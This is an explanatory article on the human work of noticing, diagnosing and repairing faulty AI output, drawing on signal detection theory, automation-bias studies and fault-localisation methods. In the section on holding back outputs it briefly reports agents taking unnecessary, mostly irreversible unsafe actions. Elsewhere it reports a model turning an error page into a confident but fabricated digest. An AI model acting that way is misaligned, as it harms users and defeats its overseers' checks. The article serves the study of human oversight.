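# Human roles when AI output fails: noticing, diagnosing and repairing faulty AI work

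## What does a person have to do when an AI's work is wrong?

People now have AI systems produce whole pieces of work, such as computer code, contracts and summaries of medical records. Much of this work comes from AI agents, which are programs built around a language model that carry out a task over many steps, using tools such as databases and web browsers. Some of the work is wrong, and a person then has to notice the error, find out where and why it happened, and fix it.

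A person checking a two-line email from an AI can notice, diagnose and fix a fault in a few seconds, and has no reason to think of this as more than one job. In longer work, these become separate tasks that start from different information, produce different results and often fall to different people. Researchers studied this division in industrial plants decades before AI agents existed, and much of the vocabulary comes from that research.

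### A faulty sales report

Suppose a retailer has an AI agent prepare its monthly sales report in eight steps. The agent (1) exports the month's orders from a database, (2) removes duplicates, (3) selects the orders that count as sales, (4) converts foreign currencies to dollars, (5) adds up the sales for each region, (6) computes the total, (7) draws the charts and (8) writes a summary for the managers. The retailer doesn't count refunded orders as sales, but in step 3 the agent keeps every order that a customer paid for, including $40,000 of orders that the retailer later refunded. The report therefore gives a total of $520,000 instead of $480,000.

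An employee in accounts compares the total with the month's bank receipts, net of refunds, and sees that they don't match. The employee knows only that the report is wrong. An analyst then opens the record of the agent's run, works through the intermediate results, and finds that refunded orders are still in the list after step 3 because the filter checks for payment but not for refunds. A programmer corrects the filter, reruns the work from step 3, and checks the new total against the bank receipts.

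The first person has flagged the output, the second has diagnosed the fault, and the third has repaired the work. A fourth task, production, is to make the report from the orders without using the agent's version. It belongs in the comparison because a person can always start again instead of repairing the agent's work.

| Task | What the person starts from | What the person must deliver | In the sales report |
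|---|---|---|---|
| Flagging | The output, and something to compare it with | A yes or no: is this wrong or suspect? | The total disagrees with the bank |
| Diagnosis | A flagged output, and some record of how the AI made it | A place and a cause | Step 3; the filter ignores refunds |
| Repair | The faulty work, its requirements and usually a diagnosis | A corrected and checked piece of work | New filter, steps 3 to 8 rerun, $480,000 confirmed |
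| Production | The request and the raw materials | A new piece of work | A report made from the orders by hand |

Flagging a failure produces only a yes or no, but it requires a standard, and the standard is sometimes in dispute. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004), a standard set of definitions for engineers, points out that a system can comply with its written specification and still be unacceptable to its users, so recognising a failure may take judgement. If nobody had told the agent how to treat refunds, a manager who wanted gross sales would call $520,000 correct. A good flag also includes more than a yes or no. Google's *Effective Troubleshooting*, a chapter from the company's handbook for the engineers who keep its services running, asks anyone who reports a problem to give the expected behaviour, the actual behaviour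 and, if possible, a way to reproduce it. "The report has $520,000, the bank has $480,000" covers the first two, and the $40,000 difference gives the analyst a specific amount to look for.

Diagnosis involves localisation, which means finding the step, line or passage where the fault entered, and explanation, which means working out why it did. The analyst could locate the fault without explaining it, by comparing the list of orders before and after step 3 and seeing that the refunds should have been removed there. Several explanations would fit that location. The agent may have ignored a clear instruction, the instruction may not have mentioned refunds, or the database may mark refunded orders only as paid. Each calls for a different correction, and in the last case the correction may lie outside the agent's work.

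People usually notice a problem some way from where it began. Avizienis and colleagues use three terms to describe this. A *fault* is the cause, here the filter. An *error* is the part of the system's state that the fault has made wrong, here the list of orders after step 3. A *failure* is the moment when the service users receive becomes incorrect, here when the report reaches the managers' desks. Between the fault and the failure, errors cause further errors. The wrong list produces wrong regional sums, which produce wrong charts and a wrong sentence in the summary. A fault can also lie dormant. In a month without refunds, the same filter would produce a correct report, and no comparison with the bank would reveal the fault.

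Repair includes checking the correction. In the scheme of Avizienis and colleagues, engineers remove a fault by verification, diagnosis and correction, then verify again in case the correction has caused new damage. Someone who types $480,000 over $520,000 has corrected the headline figure, but the regional figures still add up to $520,000 and next month's report will have the same fault, so they have repaired neither the report nor the process behind it.

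These definitions divide the work into tasks, but whether each task also draws on a separate skill is an empirical question.

### Detection, diagnosis and compensation

The division goes back to research on people who supervise automated plants, vehicles and networks. Once automatic controllers handled the routine running of a plant, its operators mostly watched. Bainbridge (1983) described an operator who monitors the system and, when it isn't working properly, either calls a more experienced colleague or takes over. In Bainbridge's account, the operator needs manual control skills to take over and stabilise the process, and cognitive skills to diagnose the fault. Rouse's *Models of human problem solving* (1983) reviewed models of how operators cope with system failures under the headings of detection, diagnosis and compensation.

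Jelsma and Bijlstra (1990), in *Process*, give the plainest statement of the scheme of detection, diagnosis and compensation. They built a simulated distillation plant for research on training operators. Six automatic controllers keep the flows, levels and temperature of a water-alcohol mixture near their targets. When a value leaves its permitted range, a horn sounds and its controller flashes red on the screen. The operator detects the problem by noticing these signals. To diagnose it, the operator calls up graphs of the controller's recent behaviour and checks a series of conditions. For example, the operator should conclude that the plant has a leak if the controller is on automatic, the valve has moved to correct the deviation and is at or near the end of its travel, and the value is still not returning to its target. The operator then compensates by stabilising the system as fast as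 possible, which usually means sending a repair crew and, where possible, controlling the process by hand in the meantime. The simulator separately counted wrong diagnoses, in which the operator sent a crew to mend something that was not broken.

Detection in this scheme corresponds to flagging, and diagnosis has the same name in both. Compensation has no exact equivalent among the four tasks. It mainly means keeping things safe while the fault is still there. Jelsma and Bijlstra list it last, but it can start before the fault is diagnosed. Rouse and Henneman (1988), in *Human Problem Solving in Complex Dynamic Environments*, separated compensation from repair more sharply. Operators monitoring a simulated communications network had to diagnose a failure, compensate for its impact and restore normal operation. In one version, traffic bound for a failed node waited at the node before it, which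 could then overfill and fail too. Operators who took a long time to find the original failure had more failures to deal with by the end.

Google's handbook says that in a major outage, engineers should first make the system work as well as it can, by diverting traffic, dropping it or switching off parts of the service, and only then look for the root cause. It borrows this rule from pilot training, which teaches that the first duty in an emergency is to fly the airplane. If a fault is corrupting data, it may be better to freeze the whole system than to let it run while someone investigates. The handbook also advises engineers to preserve evidence, such as logs, so they can diagnose the fault later.

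For AI work, the counterpart of compensation is to withdraw an output or hold it back. The accounts employee can ask the managers not to use the sales report, and can pause the next scheduled run, without knowing that step 3 is at fault. The employee needs only a flag and the authority to act on it. Preserving the evidence matters here too, because a colleague who hurriedly reruns the agent may overwrite the list of orders that the analyst needs to see. Holding back a report is often less disruptive than compensating for a fault in a plant, because a distillation column can't wait a day as a report can. But the managers still go without their figures, needlessly if the flag was mistaken.

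The remedy is much weaker when the agent acts on the world as well as writing about it. If the agent had also paid sales commissions out of its $520,000, withdrawing the report would not bring the money back. A safety audit in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) found 65 unsafe actions in the records of agents working on long tasks. Three quarters were irreversible, and none was necessary for the task. A person has to stop an irreversible action before it happens or settle for preventing the next one.

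### Silent and visible faults

The sales report contains a silent fault. No step crashed, no warning appeared, and $520,000 is a believable figure for the month. If someone had renamed the database column that step 3 reads, the step might have stopped with an error message. That message would have revealed the fault, and people could have gone straight to diagnosing it.

Visibility therefore depends on the checks around the work as much as on the fault itself. If an automatic check compared the total with the bank, the same mistake in step 3 would become visible. Avizienis and colleagues point out that such a check can raise a false alarm or miss a real failure. Jelsma and Bijlstra built both kinds of error into their simulator. When its alarm system failed, the operator's only cue was an unusually large gap between a value and its target.

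An experiment on AI agents shows how much difference an alarm makes. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, gave six language models, none of them from the current frontier, multi-step tasks and made one of their tools malfunction partway through. Some faults produced an explicit error, such as a timeout or a missing tool. Others returned a value of the right form with the wrong content, such as a number that was off by 20 to 60 percent. The agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error and in 58.8% of trials with a wrong value. The second figure overstates how well they detected wrong values, since they also reported problems in 26.8% of trials with no injected fault. The surplus in the sales report is about 8% of the true total, a smaller error than in any of Kraishan's altered numbers.

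Good checks can make up for an agent's failure to notice its mistakes. In *Locating Hidden Failures*, coding agents overlooked their own mistakes in 76% of cases but still solved 72% of their tasks, because tests exposed the errors and confirmed the fixes. Agents that operate a computer through its screen usually noticed their mistakes but solved only 19% of their tasks. The study's explanation is that they lacked comparable feedback.

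A silent fault may also consist of something missing. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) uses the term silent failure for an agent that leaves its task incomplete while raising no exception, returning no error code and showing no unusual delay. A sales report that omitted one region without comment would fit. (Older engineering texts can confuse a reader here. Avizienis and colleagues reserve "silent failure" for a system that delivers nothing at all, and call a failure without a warning "unsignaled".)

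A language model can also turn an error into readable prose. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, documented 22 incidents over about eight weeks in a personal-assistant system that ran some 40 scheduled jobs. In one, a logging bug saved a web server's error page instead of the day's news. A language model then wrote the page up as an industry analysis of a crisis at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the system sent this to the user as a routine digest. Every automated test had passed. People reading the output caught roughly 70% of the silent failures, some of which had lasted as long as 60 days. Wu included only incidents that the automated checks had missed, so the study cannot show how often such checks succeed, and it covers only one system, which Wu designed and runs. It does show that a system with 4,286 tests can still depend on people to notice errors in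 its output.

Users often give no sign that an AI's work is wrong. For *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) had an AI model label 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. In 79% of the conversations that had gone wrong, the user gave no overt indication of a problem. The paper calls these failures "invisible", a term that describes the user's behaviour, so it covers users who spotted the mistake and left in annoyance as well as those who believed it. Many of the conversations had only one user message, which left no later turn in which to complain, and the invisible share among longer conversations was 50%. When newer models answered a sample of the same requests, the failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%, and most of the remaining failures were still invisible. If a user spots a mistake but doesn't mention it, nobody else has anything to diagnose.

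### Tasks, roles and people

Flagging, diagnosis, repair and production are tasks. A role is a standing assignment of one or more tasks to a person, ideally with the authority to do them, and one person may hold several roles. In a small shop, the owner might compare the report with the bank's records, trace the mistake and correct the filter in one afternoon. A large retailer might split the same work among three departments, and then someone has to pass the flag to the analyst and the diagnosis to the programmer.

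The role that laws and company policies mention most is the overseer, a person assigned to watch an AI system's work and intervene when it is wrong. According to *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025), overseers may have to detect malfunctions and inaccurate or risky outputs, take over manual control, overwrite an output, stop the system, or call in others such as its developers. This list mixes flagging, compensation and repair, and an overseer who calls in the developers leaves the diagnosis to them.

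The overseer and the user can be different people. In an example from Ditz and colleagues, a patient uses a mental-health chatbot while an overseer monitors the conversation for signs of danger, although the patient may well be the first to notice a bad answer. An overseer doesn't have to be an expert in the subject, either. A doctor or a judge can assess individual outputs on their merits, while a colleague without that training can learn to recognise when the system is malfunctioning. A hospital may want both on the same team.

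## What does it take to notice that an output is wrong?

A person checking an AI's work can err by accepting a wrong output or by flagging a correct one. Flagging everything avoids the first mistake and flagging nothing avoids the second, so neither error rate alone measures how good a checker is. Psychologists use signal detection theory to measure separately how well a person distinguishes wrong outputs from correct ones and how readily that person calls an output wrong.

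### Hits, false alarms and the criterion

The hit rate is the share of wrong outputs that a person flags. The false alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that the person flags. Signal detection theory assumes that every output looks suspicious to some degree. Wrong outputs look more suspicious on average, but some correct outputs look odd and some wrong ones look fine. The person flags an output when its suspiciousness passes a threshold called the criterion.

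If suspiciousness follows a bell curve of the same width for wrong and for correct outputs, the two rates are enough to work out how far apart the curves lie and where the person has set the threshold. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies the theory to language models that must decide when to act, gives the standard formulas:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

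The function z turns a share into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Half of the curve lies below the middle, so z(0.50) is 0. About 84% lies below the point one standard deviation above the middle, so z(0.84) is about 1, and by symmetry z(0.16) is about −1. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the peaks of the two curves. When d′ is 0, the person can't tell wrong outputs from correct ones. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the peaks. A positive c means the person wants strong evidence before saying "wrong", and so leans towards accepting.

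Suppose two employees check the same AI-written reports. Ana flags 84% of the wrong ones and 50% of the correct ones. Ben flags 50% of the wrong ones and 16% of the correct ones. Ana catches more faults, but the two are equally good at telling wrong reports from correct ones (both have a d′ of about 1). They differ only in their criterion, which is how readily they flag a report (−0.5 for Ana, +0.5 for Ben). If a manager tells Ben to be more suspicious, he will catch more faults but also flag more correct reports. He needs better evidence or more skill to catch more faults without raising more false alarms.

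### Programmers judging AI-written assertions

An assertion is a line of code that checks a condition while a program runs and raises an error if the condition is false. Some researchers have proposed that AI should write assertions about its code, so that people can review a few short statements about what the code should do instead of the code itself. This works only if people can tell correct assertions from incorrect ones.

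Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested this with 86 Python programmers, two thirds of them professionals. Each programmer saw ten short functions. Each function came with a description of what it should do, code they could assume was right, and an AI-written assertion about its result. They had to decide whether the assertion was correct, meaning that it would never raise an error when the function gave a correct result. The study used 26 functions, each with one correct and one incorrect assertion, and the experimenters balanced the two kinds.

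One function returns the elements two lists share, sorted and without duplicates. For the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], it should return [1]. The incorrect assertion looks plausible, but it keeps duplicates from the first list, so it requires [1, 1] and raises an error when the function correctly returns [1].

The programmers recognised 73.9% of the correct assertions as correct and only 49.0% of the incorrect ones as incorrect. They had some ability to tell the difference, because they flagged only 26% of the correct assertions, whereas a coin toss would have flagged about half of both kinds. With a hit rate of 0.49 and a false alarm rate of 0.26, z is about −0.03 and −0.64. This gives a d′ of about 0.6, which indicates that they were weak at telling correct assertions from incorrect ones, and a c of about 0.33, which indicates that they leaned towards accepting assertions.

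These pooled figures combine assertions with very different results. For the function that finds common elements, programmers flagged 10% of the incorrect assertions and 8% of the correct ones, a d′ of about 0.1. For a function about matching parentheses, they flagged 82% of both the incorrect and the correct assertions, so d′ was about 0, with a lean towards rejecting. For a function that requires its inputs to be whole numbers, they flagged 75% of the incorrect assertions and 18% of the correct ones, a d′ of about 1.6. These percentages are rough because each rests on only a dozen or so judgments. Still, a checker who does well on one output may be almost unable to detect the fault in the next.

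The programmers rated their confidence at about 4 out of 5 whether or not the assertion was correct, and whether or not they had judged it correctly. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) likewise found that people who had missed a silent fault in an agent's work were often highly confident. A manager therefore can't find the missed faults by asking reviewers which items they felt unsure about.

The time programmers took was a better indicator of whether they caught an incorrect assertion. Those who caught one took 123 seconds on average, and those who wrongly accepted one took 97. Someone who already suspects a fault may spend extra time confirming it, so this difference doesn't prove that slowing people down would make them catch more errors.

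A follow-up study suggests that people do exactly that. Kaufman and colleagues asked ten more programmers to think aloud while judging five assertions each, and heard five strategies:

- comparing the assertion with the description or code clause by clause
- tracing the logic of the assertion from start to finish
- trying an example that the assertion should pass
- looking for an example on which it fails
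- going by intuition

The programmers looked for a failing example in 18 of the 29 cases in which they judged an assertion incorrect, and in 14 of those 18 they used it to confirm an existing suspicion. Few looked for one when an assertion seemed correct. Programmers may therefore miss an incorrect assertion that raises no suspicion, because they don't try the test most likely to expose the error.

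Clause-by-clause comparison worked best on assertions that suited it. A programmer who had the description's requirements in view could see that one was missing from the assertion about whole numbers. But the faulty assertion about common elements contains something for each requirement, and its fault appears only when one works out what happens to duplicates. Intuition played a part in 12 of the 50 judgments, and 7 of those 12 were wrong, compared with 4 of the other 38. Intuition may not have caused these errors, though, because people may fall back on it when an assertion is hard.

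Neither programming experience nor experience with Python, assertions or language models predicted accuracy. The assertions came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now old, and the functions were short. A current model would presumably write fewer incorrect assertions, but people wouldn't necessarily find the remaining ones easier to spot.

### Do explanations help?

In an experiment by Kaufman and colleagues, AI-written comments explaining assertions in plain language did not improve programmers' accuracy overall, although the researchers had preregistered the prediction that they would make errors easier to see. Some assertions had no comment, and others had one that matched the assertion exactly, claimed too much, claimed too little, or did both. Even the exact comments were not significantly better than none. Programmers also spent longer on items with exact comments, about 114 seconds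 compared with 94 for items without a comment.

Comments that left out part of what the assertion checked seem to have made participants less accurate and more confident. Accuracy was 54% with these comments and 63% with no comment, while confidence rose from 3.99 to 4.25 out of 5. The rise in confidence is fairly well supported, but the evidence for lower accuracy is weaker because the difference was statistically significant only in the comparison with exact comments (p = 0.037, not corrected for multiple tests).

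An experiment in medicine, reported in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), appears to support the opposite conclusion. The researchers gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. Some worked without AI. The rest saw GPT-4 output in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked without AI. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps doctors identify and correct the model's errors.

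The detailed figures support only part of that conclusion. When the model's diagnosis was wrong, radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis in about 30% of cases if they had seen the reasoning, 25% to 31% if they had seen a bare diagnosis, and 63% to 80% if they had seen the list. Step-by-step reasoning was therefore much safer than a list, which may have made the options look complete, but it was no better than a bare diagnosis at helping radiologists reject a wrong one. Its advantage over a bare diagnosis seems to come from radiologists accepting correct diagnoses somewhat more often, and from the model being right more often (80% of cases with step-by-step reasoning, 75% without). This evidence suggests that an explanation can make people more willing to accept an output without making them better at noticing when it is wrong.

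### How many flags are right?

How likely a flagged output is to be wrong depends on the checker and on the base rate, which is the share of all outputs that are wrong. About half of the assertions in the programming experiment were incorrect, but an organisation that uses a decent AI system will usually face a much lower share.

Suppose checkers with the programmers' pooled rates, 0.49 and 0.26, review 1,000 outputs.

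| | 5% of outputs are wrong | 50% of outputs are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 50 | 500 |
| Wrong outputs flagged | about 25 | 245 |
| Correct outputs flagged | 247 | 130 |
| Share of flags that are right | 9% | 65% |
| Share of unflagged outputs that are wrong | 3.5% | 41% |

The checkers are equally good in both columns, but when 5% of outputs are wrong, more than nine out of ten flags are false. The analyst diagnosing the flagged outputs will spend most of the time looking for faults that don't exist, and may stop taking flags seriously. Accepted outputs are only a little safer than unchecked ones, with 3.5% wrong instead of 5%.

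Better checkers help less than one might expect. Someone with a d′ of 2 and a neutral criterion would flag 84% of wrong outputs and 16% of correct ones, which is far better than the programmers did. If 5% of outputs were wrong, about 22% of that person's flags would be right, because even a low false alarm rate produces many false alarms when nearly all outputs are correct.

Accuracy is misleading for the same reason. At a base rate of 5%, someone who accepts every output without looking is right 95% of the time, while the programmers would be right about 73% of the time. In the 5% column, they raise about ten false alarms for every fault they catch. Even ignoring the time they spend reviewing, their review is worthwhile only if letting a wrong output through is more than about ten times as bad as investigating a correct one. That may well be true for a drug dose, but hardly for the wording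 of a routine email.

### What a person can flag by

The accounts employee in the sales example had a great advantage over the programmers in having a bank total to compare with the agent's. Such an outside reference may be a source document, an independent total or a test that the output must pass. Using one can take very little knowledge of the subject. The employee only needed to know that the two totals should agree, not how the agent selects orders. But a reference reveals only faults that affect what the person compares. If the agent had credited sales to the wrong region, the totals could still have matched.

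Without a reference, a person can carefully check the output for contradictions. If the regional figures add up to $520,000 and the summary gives $480,000, at least one figure is wrong. This check would not have exposed the refunds, because every figure in the report came from the same faulty list and so they all agreed with one another.

A person may also flag an output because it violates an expectation. A manager who has read two years of monthly reports would question a total of $5 million. But $520,000 was believable, so this check would not have caught it. Expectations can also mislead when something unusual has really happened. Finally, domain knowledge can help a person notice an error. An accountant who read the rule in step 3 would see that it lets refunded orders through and know why that matters, without needing the bank's figure.

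A layperson lacks the domain knowledge but can still notice errors by reading closely for contradictions, by comparing the output with expectations that come from familiarity, or by checking it against an outside reference, if someone supplies one in a form the layperson can understand. Machine translation is a good test of how well these methods work, since a user who doesn't know one of the two languages also lacks the domain knowledge.

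Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, ran an experiment with 452 visitors to a language museum in Washington. To help a fictional Spanish speaker retrace her steps through the museum, the visitors read four of her messages in Spanish with an English translation, judged each translation, and chose which of two pictures matched the message. Two of the four translations had errors. Some were errors of fluency, which make the English odd, as when a stringed instrument became a "bristle instrument". Others were errors of adequacy, which change the meaning but can still read smoothly. In one message the woman had stepped on letters and signs in many languages, but the translation read "Write letters and signs of many languages."

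Visitors with high proficiency in Spanish noticed errors of both fluency and adequacy. Those with some Spanish noticed only errors of fluency, and those with no Spanish noticed neither. The last result is surprising, because English speakers who had checked the materials beforehand could spot the odd phrasing from the English alone. But it rests on only 63 people, spread over three versions of the experiment, so the experiment could have missed a modest ability to notice odd English. Xiao and colleagues think that people without Spanish relied on bad translations because they had no strategy for assessing them, not because they were sure the translations were right.

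Giving laypeople a reference they can read does help. Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *Should I Share this Translation?*, showed 73 English speakers with little or no Spanish 20 pieces of COVID-19 guidance with Spanish translations. Half of the translations were good enough to share with a Spanish-speaking neighbour and half needed a bilingual person to review them first. Participants judged each one unaided and then again with one of four aids:

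| Aid | What the participant saw | Correct decisions with the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Question table | Questions about the text, answered once from the English original and once from the Spanish translated back into English | 77% |
| Back-translation | The Spanish translated back into English | 72% |
| Explanation | An AI model's assessment of the translation | 69% |
| Highlights | Suspected errors marked in the Spanish text | 65% |

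The question table and the back-translation let participants who couldn't read Spanish check a translation by comparing two English texts. The highlights marked words they couldn't read. Participants also changed a correct decision to an incorrect one more often after reading an explanation (13% of cases) than after seeing the back-translation or the question table (7% to 8%). In every group except the one that read explanations, participants found it easier to confirm good translations than to catch bad ones. A back-translation is a less independent reference than a bank statement, because the program that makes it can introduce new errors or hide existing ones.

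### Automation bias

Often the checker has to judge the AI's output and also answer the underlying question, such as whether a scan shows a disease, while seeing the AI's answer. Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated suggestion and disregard evidence against it, can then lead the checker to follow a wrong suggestion or to overlook a problem because the system gave no warning of it.

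*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) measured nine radiologists' tendency to follow wrong AI suggestions. The radiologists looked for aneurysms, dangerous bulges in the arteries, in 20 brain scans. They read each scan once with a commercial AI system and once without it, at least four weeks apart. In half of the scans, the system had marked at least one harmless structure as an aneurysm. The radiologists had seen five correct examples beforehand to build their trust, and were told to look at the AI's marks first.

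The AI's mistakes misled the least experienced readers most. These three readers had less than about a year of experience in neuroradiology. Without the AI, they were certain in 19 of 30 readings that the harmless structures it had wrongly marked were not aneurysms. With its marks in view, they were certain in only 7 of 30. For the three moderately experienced readers, the number fell from 18 to 14, a difference that chance could explain, and for the three most experienced it stayed at 19. But the AI also helped the least experienced readers find real aneurysms, raising the share they found from 69% to 100%.

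Even experienced people don't always notice that an output is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade that the radiologists believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists graded 20% of the mammograms correctly, moderately experienced ones 25%, and very experienced ones 46%. When it was right, the figures were 80%, 81% and 82%.

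The two experiments' results may differ because their tasks did. When readers choose among several grades, a wrong suggestion can shift their answer by one grade, whereas detecting an aneurysm is a yes-or-no decision. Kim and colleagues also had only three readers at each level, too few to show that experts are immune. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of radiography, found a smaller gap between novices and professionals. Wrong AI feedback lowered accuracy by 9.6% among students and by 4.3% among qualified radiographers.

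Experience seems to help in medical imaging, although it made no measurable difference among the programmers. One plausible reason is that radiologists spend much of their careers telling aneurysms and tumours from harmless look-alikes, which is the judgment the experiments require. Programmers may get little practice at checking someone else's logical statements. If so, noticing errors depends on practice at the particular judgment rather than on seniority in the field.

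General training about AI doesn't ensure that people notice its errors. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025, all 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course that included the critical evaluation of AI output. They worked through six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for those who received unaltered recommendations. Since the averages include three cases with unaltered recommendations for both groups, the loss on the altered cases was probably about twice as large. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so the course may have reduced the loss, but it clearly didn't prevent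 it.

A warning about the particular case may help more. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a 2026 trial with 72 physicians trained in using AI, in which three of six recommendations again contained planted errors. Some physicians also saw a figure for ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic-light signal for each recommendation, based on ratings from three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest, though the plausible range is 1.4 to 13.9.

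A reader who sees that the AI is wrong may still act on its output. Two of the radiologists in the aneurysm study said that for legal reasons they would feel compelled to follow up a finding the AI had marked, which would mean another scan for the patient, even if they doubted the finding.

### When errors are rare

In most of these experiments, between a third and a half of the AI's outputs were wrong. In real use, people checking a good system may see dozens of correct outputs between faults, and people are more likely to miss what they are looking for when it rarely appears. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect and have found it in radiology and airport baggage screening.

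In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) had people classify images of white blood cells as cancerous or not. When 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, students missed 51.1% of them on average. As the share of cancerous cells rose, misses fell and false alarms increased, as one would expect if people change how much evidence they require before calling a cell cancerous. Someone who knows that nearly all the cells are healthy has good reason to require more evidence, so the misses aren't simply carelessness. This stricter criterion is still a problem, because a missed cancer usually matters far more than a false alarm.

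The same shift would worsen the results for the programmers, who had worked with assertions of which half were incorrect. If rarer errors moved their criterion from 0.33 to 1 and left d′ unchanged, their hit rate would fall from 49% to about 24% and their false alarm rate from 26% to about 10%. They would then miss about three quarters of the faults, and at a base rate of 5%, the share of their flags that were right would rise only from 9% to about 12%.

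People may also look less carefully. In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, participants searched images for target letters with the help of boxes drawn by a mock AI system. As the boxes became more accurate, participants did better overall but became more likely to accept a box around the wrong letter, apparently because they had stopped checking what was inside. Unlike a shift of criterion, not looking temporarily removes a person's ability to tell good output from bad. Improving an AI's accuracy can therefore make people less likely to catch its remaining errors.

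Adding reviewers and taking a majority vote helps only if each reviewer is right more often than not. If each of three independent reviewers catches a fault with probability p, the majority catches it with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p), which is lower than p whenever p is below one half. In Epping and colleagues' data, pooling more students' votes increased the share of misses when 10% of the cells were cancerous. For three reviewers with the programmers' rates, a majority vote would cut false alarms from 26% to about 17% but leave the hit rate at about 49%. These estimates assume that reviewers err independently, but nine out of ten programmers accepted the same faulty assertion about common elements.

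Feedback on known cases worked better. In a field experiment with 290 users of a medical labelling app, Epping and colleagues kept the share of cancerous cells at 20% among the images that needed labels. They mixed in images with known answers, and the app told users whether they had labelled these correctly. Cancerous cells appeared in 20% of the known images for some users and 50% for others. Users in the 20% group missed roughly 35% to 40% of the cancerous cells in the unlabelled images. Users in the 50% group missed fewer but raised more false alarms.

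An organisation could do the same for AI work by planting known faults among the outputs that its checkers review and telling them afterwards which ones they missed. It would also learn their hit rate, which it can't get from ordinary work because nobody counts the faults that everyone missed. But the planted faults would have to resemble the ones the AI makes, or the checkers would learn to find only the planted ones.

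## What does it take to find where and why it went wrong?

The person diagnosing a flagged output often has little information to work from. In the sales example, the analyst knows only that the total is $40,000 too high, and the error could have come from almost any of the eight steps.

### Narrowing the list

Diagnosis works by elimination. The analyst lists the possible causes of the symptom, runs a check whose result depends on which cause is real, and crosses out the causes that the result contradicts. The analyst keeps running such checks until one cause is left. If the results contradict every cause on the list, the real one was missing and the analyst has to think of more.

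Much of the skill is in choosing what to check. Suppose the list of possible causes includes duplicate orders that step 2 missed, refunded orders that step 3 missed, and a wrong exchange rate in step 4. The charts can't help the analyst because they would be wrong in all three cases. The orders placed in dollars are more useful because a wrong exchange rate can't affect them. If those orders alone exceed the bank's dollar receipts by $40,000, the analyst can rule out the exchange rate. Matching orders to customer payments then separates the other two causes, since a refunded order has its own payment and a duplicate doesn't.

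If the analyst can check the work at any point between steps, it is possible to find the location without thinking of causes at all. The half-split strategy is to check the result in the middle of the chain. A wrong result there puts the fault in the first half, and a correct one puts it in the second. The analyst then checks the middle of the half that remains, and so on. In the sales report, the search would go like this:

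- After step 4, the converted orders add up to $520,000, so the fault is in steps 1 to 4.
- After step 2, the list matches the month's orders in the database, without duplicates, so the fault is in step 3 or 4.
- After step 3, the list still contains refunded orders, so the fault is in step 3.

Each check halves the number of steps that could contain the fault, so finding one fault among N steps takes about log₂ N checks, rounded up. For eight steps, that is three checks. Checking in order would also have taken three here, because the fault is early, but finding a fault in either of the last two steps would have taken seven. With 130 steps, half-splitting takes at most eight checks, while checking in order can take 129.

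Splitting the steps into equal halves is best only when every step is equally likely to be at fault. If the analyst thinks step 3 has a 50% chance of being at fault and the other seven steps share the rest equally, it is better to check the list after step 3 and then, if it is wrong, after step 2. This takes two checks if step 3 is at fault and at most four if it isn't.

Three checks can still take a long day, because each one needs its own standard. After step 4, the analyst can compare the sum of the orders with the bank's total. That total is the wrong standard after step 2, when the list is supposed to contain refunded orders, so the analyst has to go back to the database.

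### When halving fails

Half-splitting works if there is one fault, someone can check the work at every point, and the error shows as soon as it enters. AI agents' work often doesn't meet these conditions.

If the agent had also used an outdated exchange rate in step 4, the same three checks would lead to step 3. An analyst who stopped there would leave the second fault in place, and someone would find it only by rerunning the work and comparing the new total with the bank's.

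Some steps leave no saved output to check. If an agent carries out steps 2 to 4 in a single program that saves only the final list, the analyst can trace the fault to that program but has to read or rerun it to narrow the fault down further. Records of AI agents often have such gaps. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 184 records of failed runs that contained each agent's output but not the instructions and context it had received. It concluded that in at least 21% of these cases a developer could not reliably tell which agent and step were responsible.

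An error can also be harmless until a later step needs what it damaged. Suppose step 1 exports the orders without the column that records refunds. The list has the right orders after steps 1 and 2, so both checks pass. Step 3 can't remove refunds without that column, so the search ends at step 3 even though the error was in step 1. The analyst would find the source only by asking why step 3 had kept the refunds, so here localisation depends on explanation, the other half of diagnosis.

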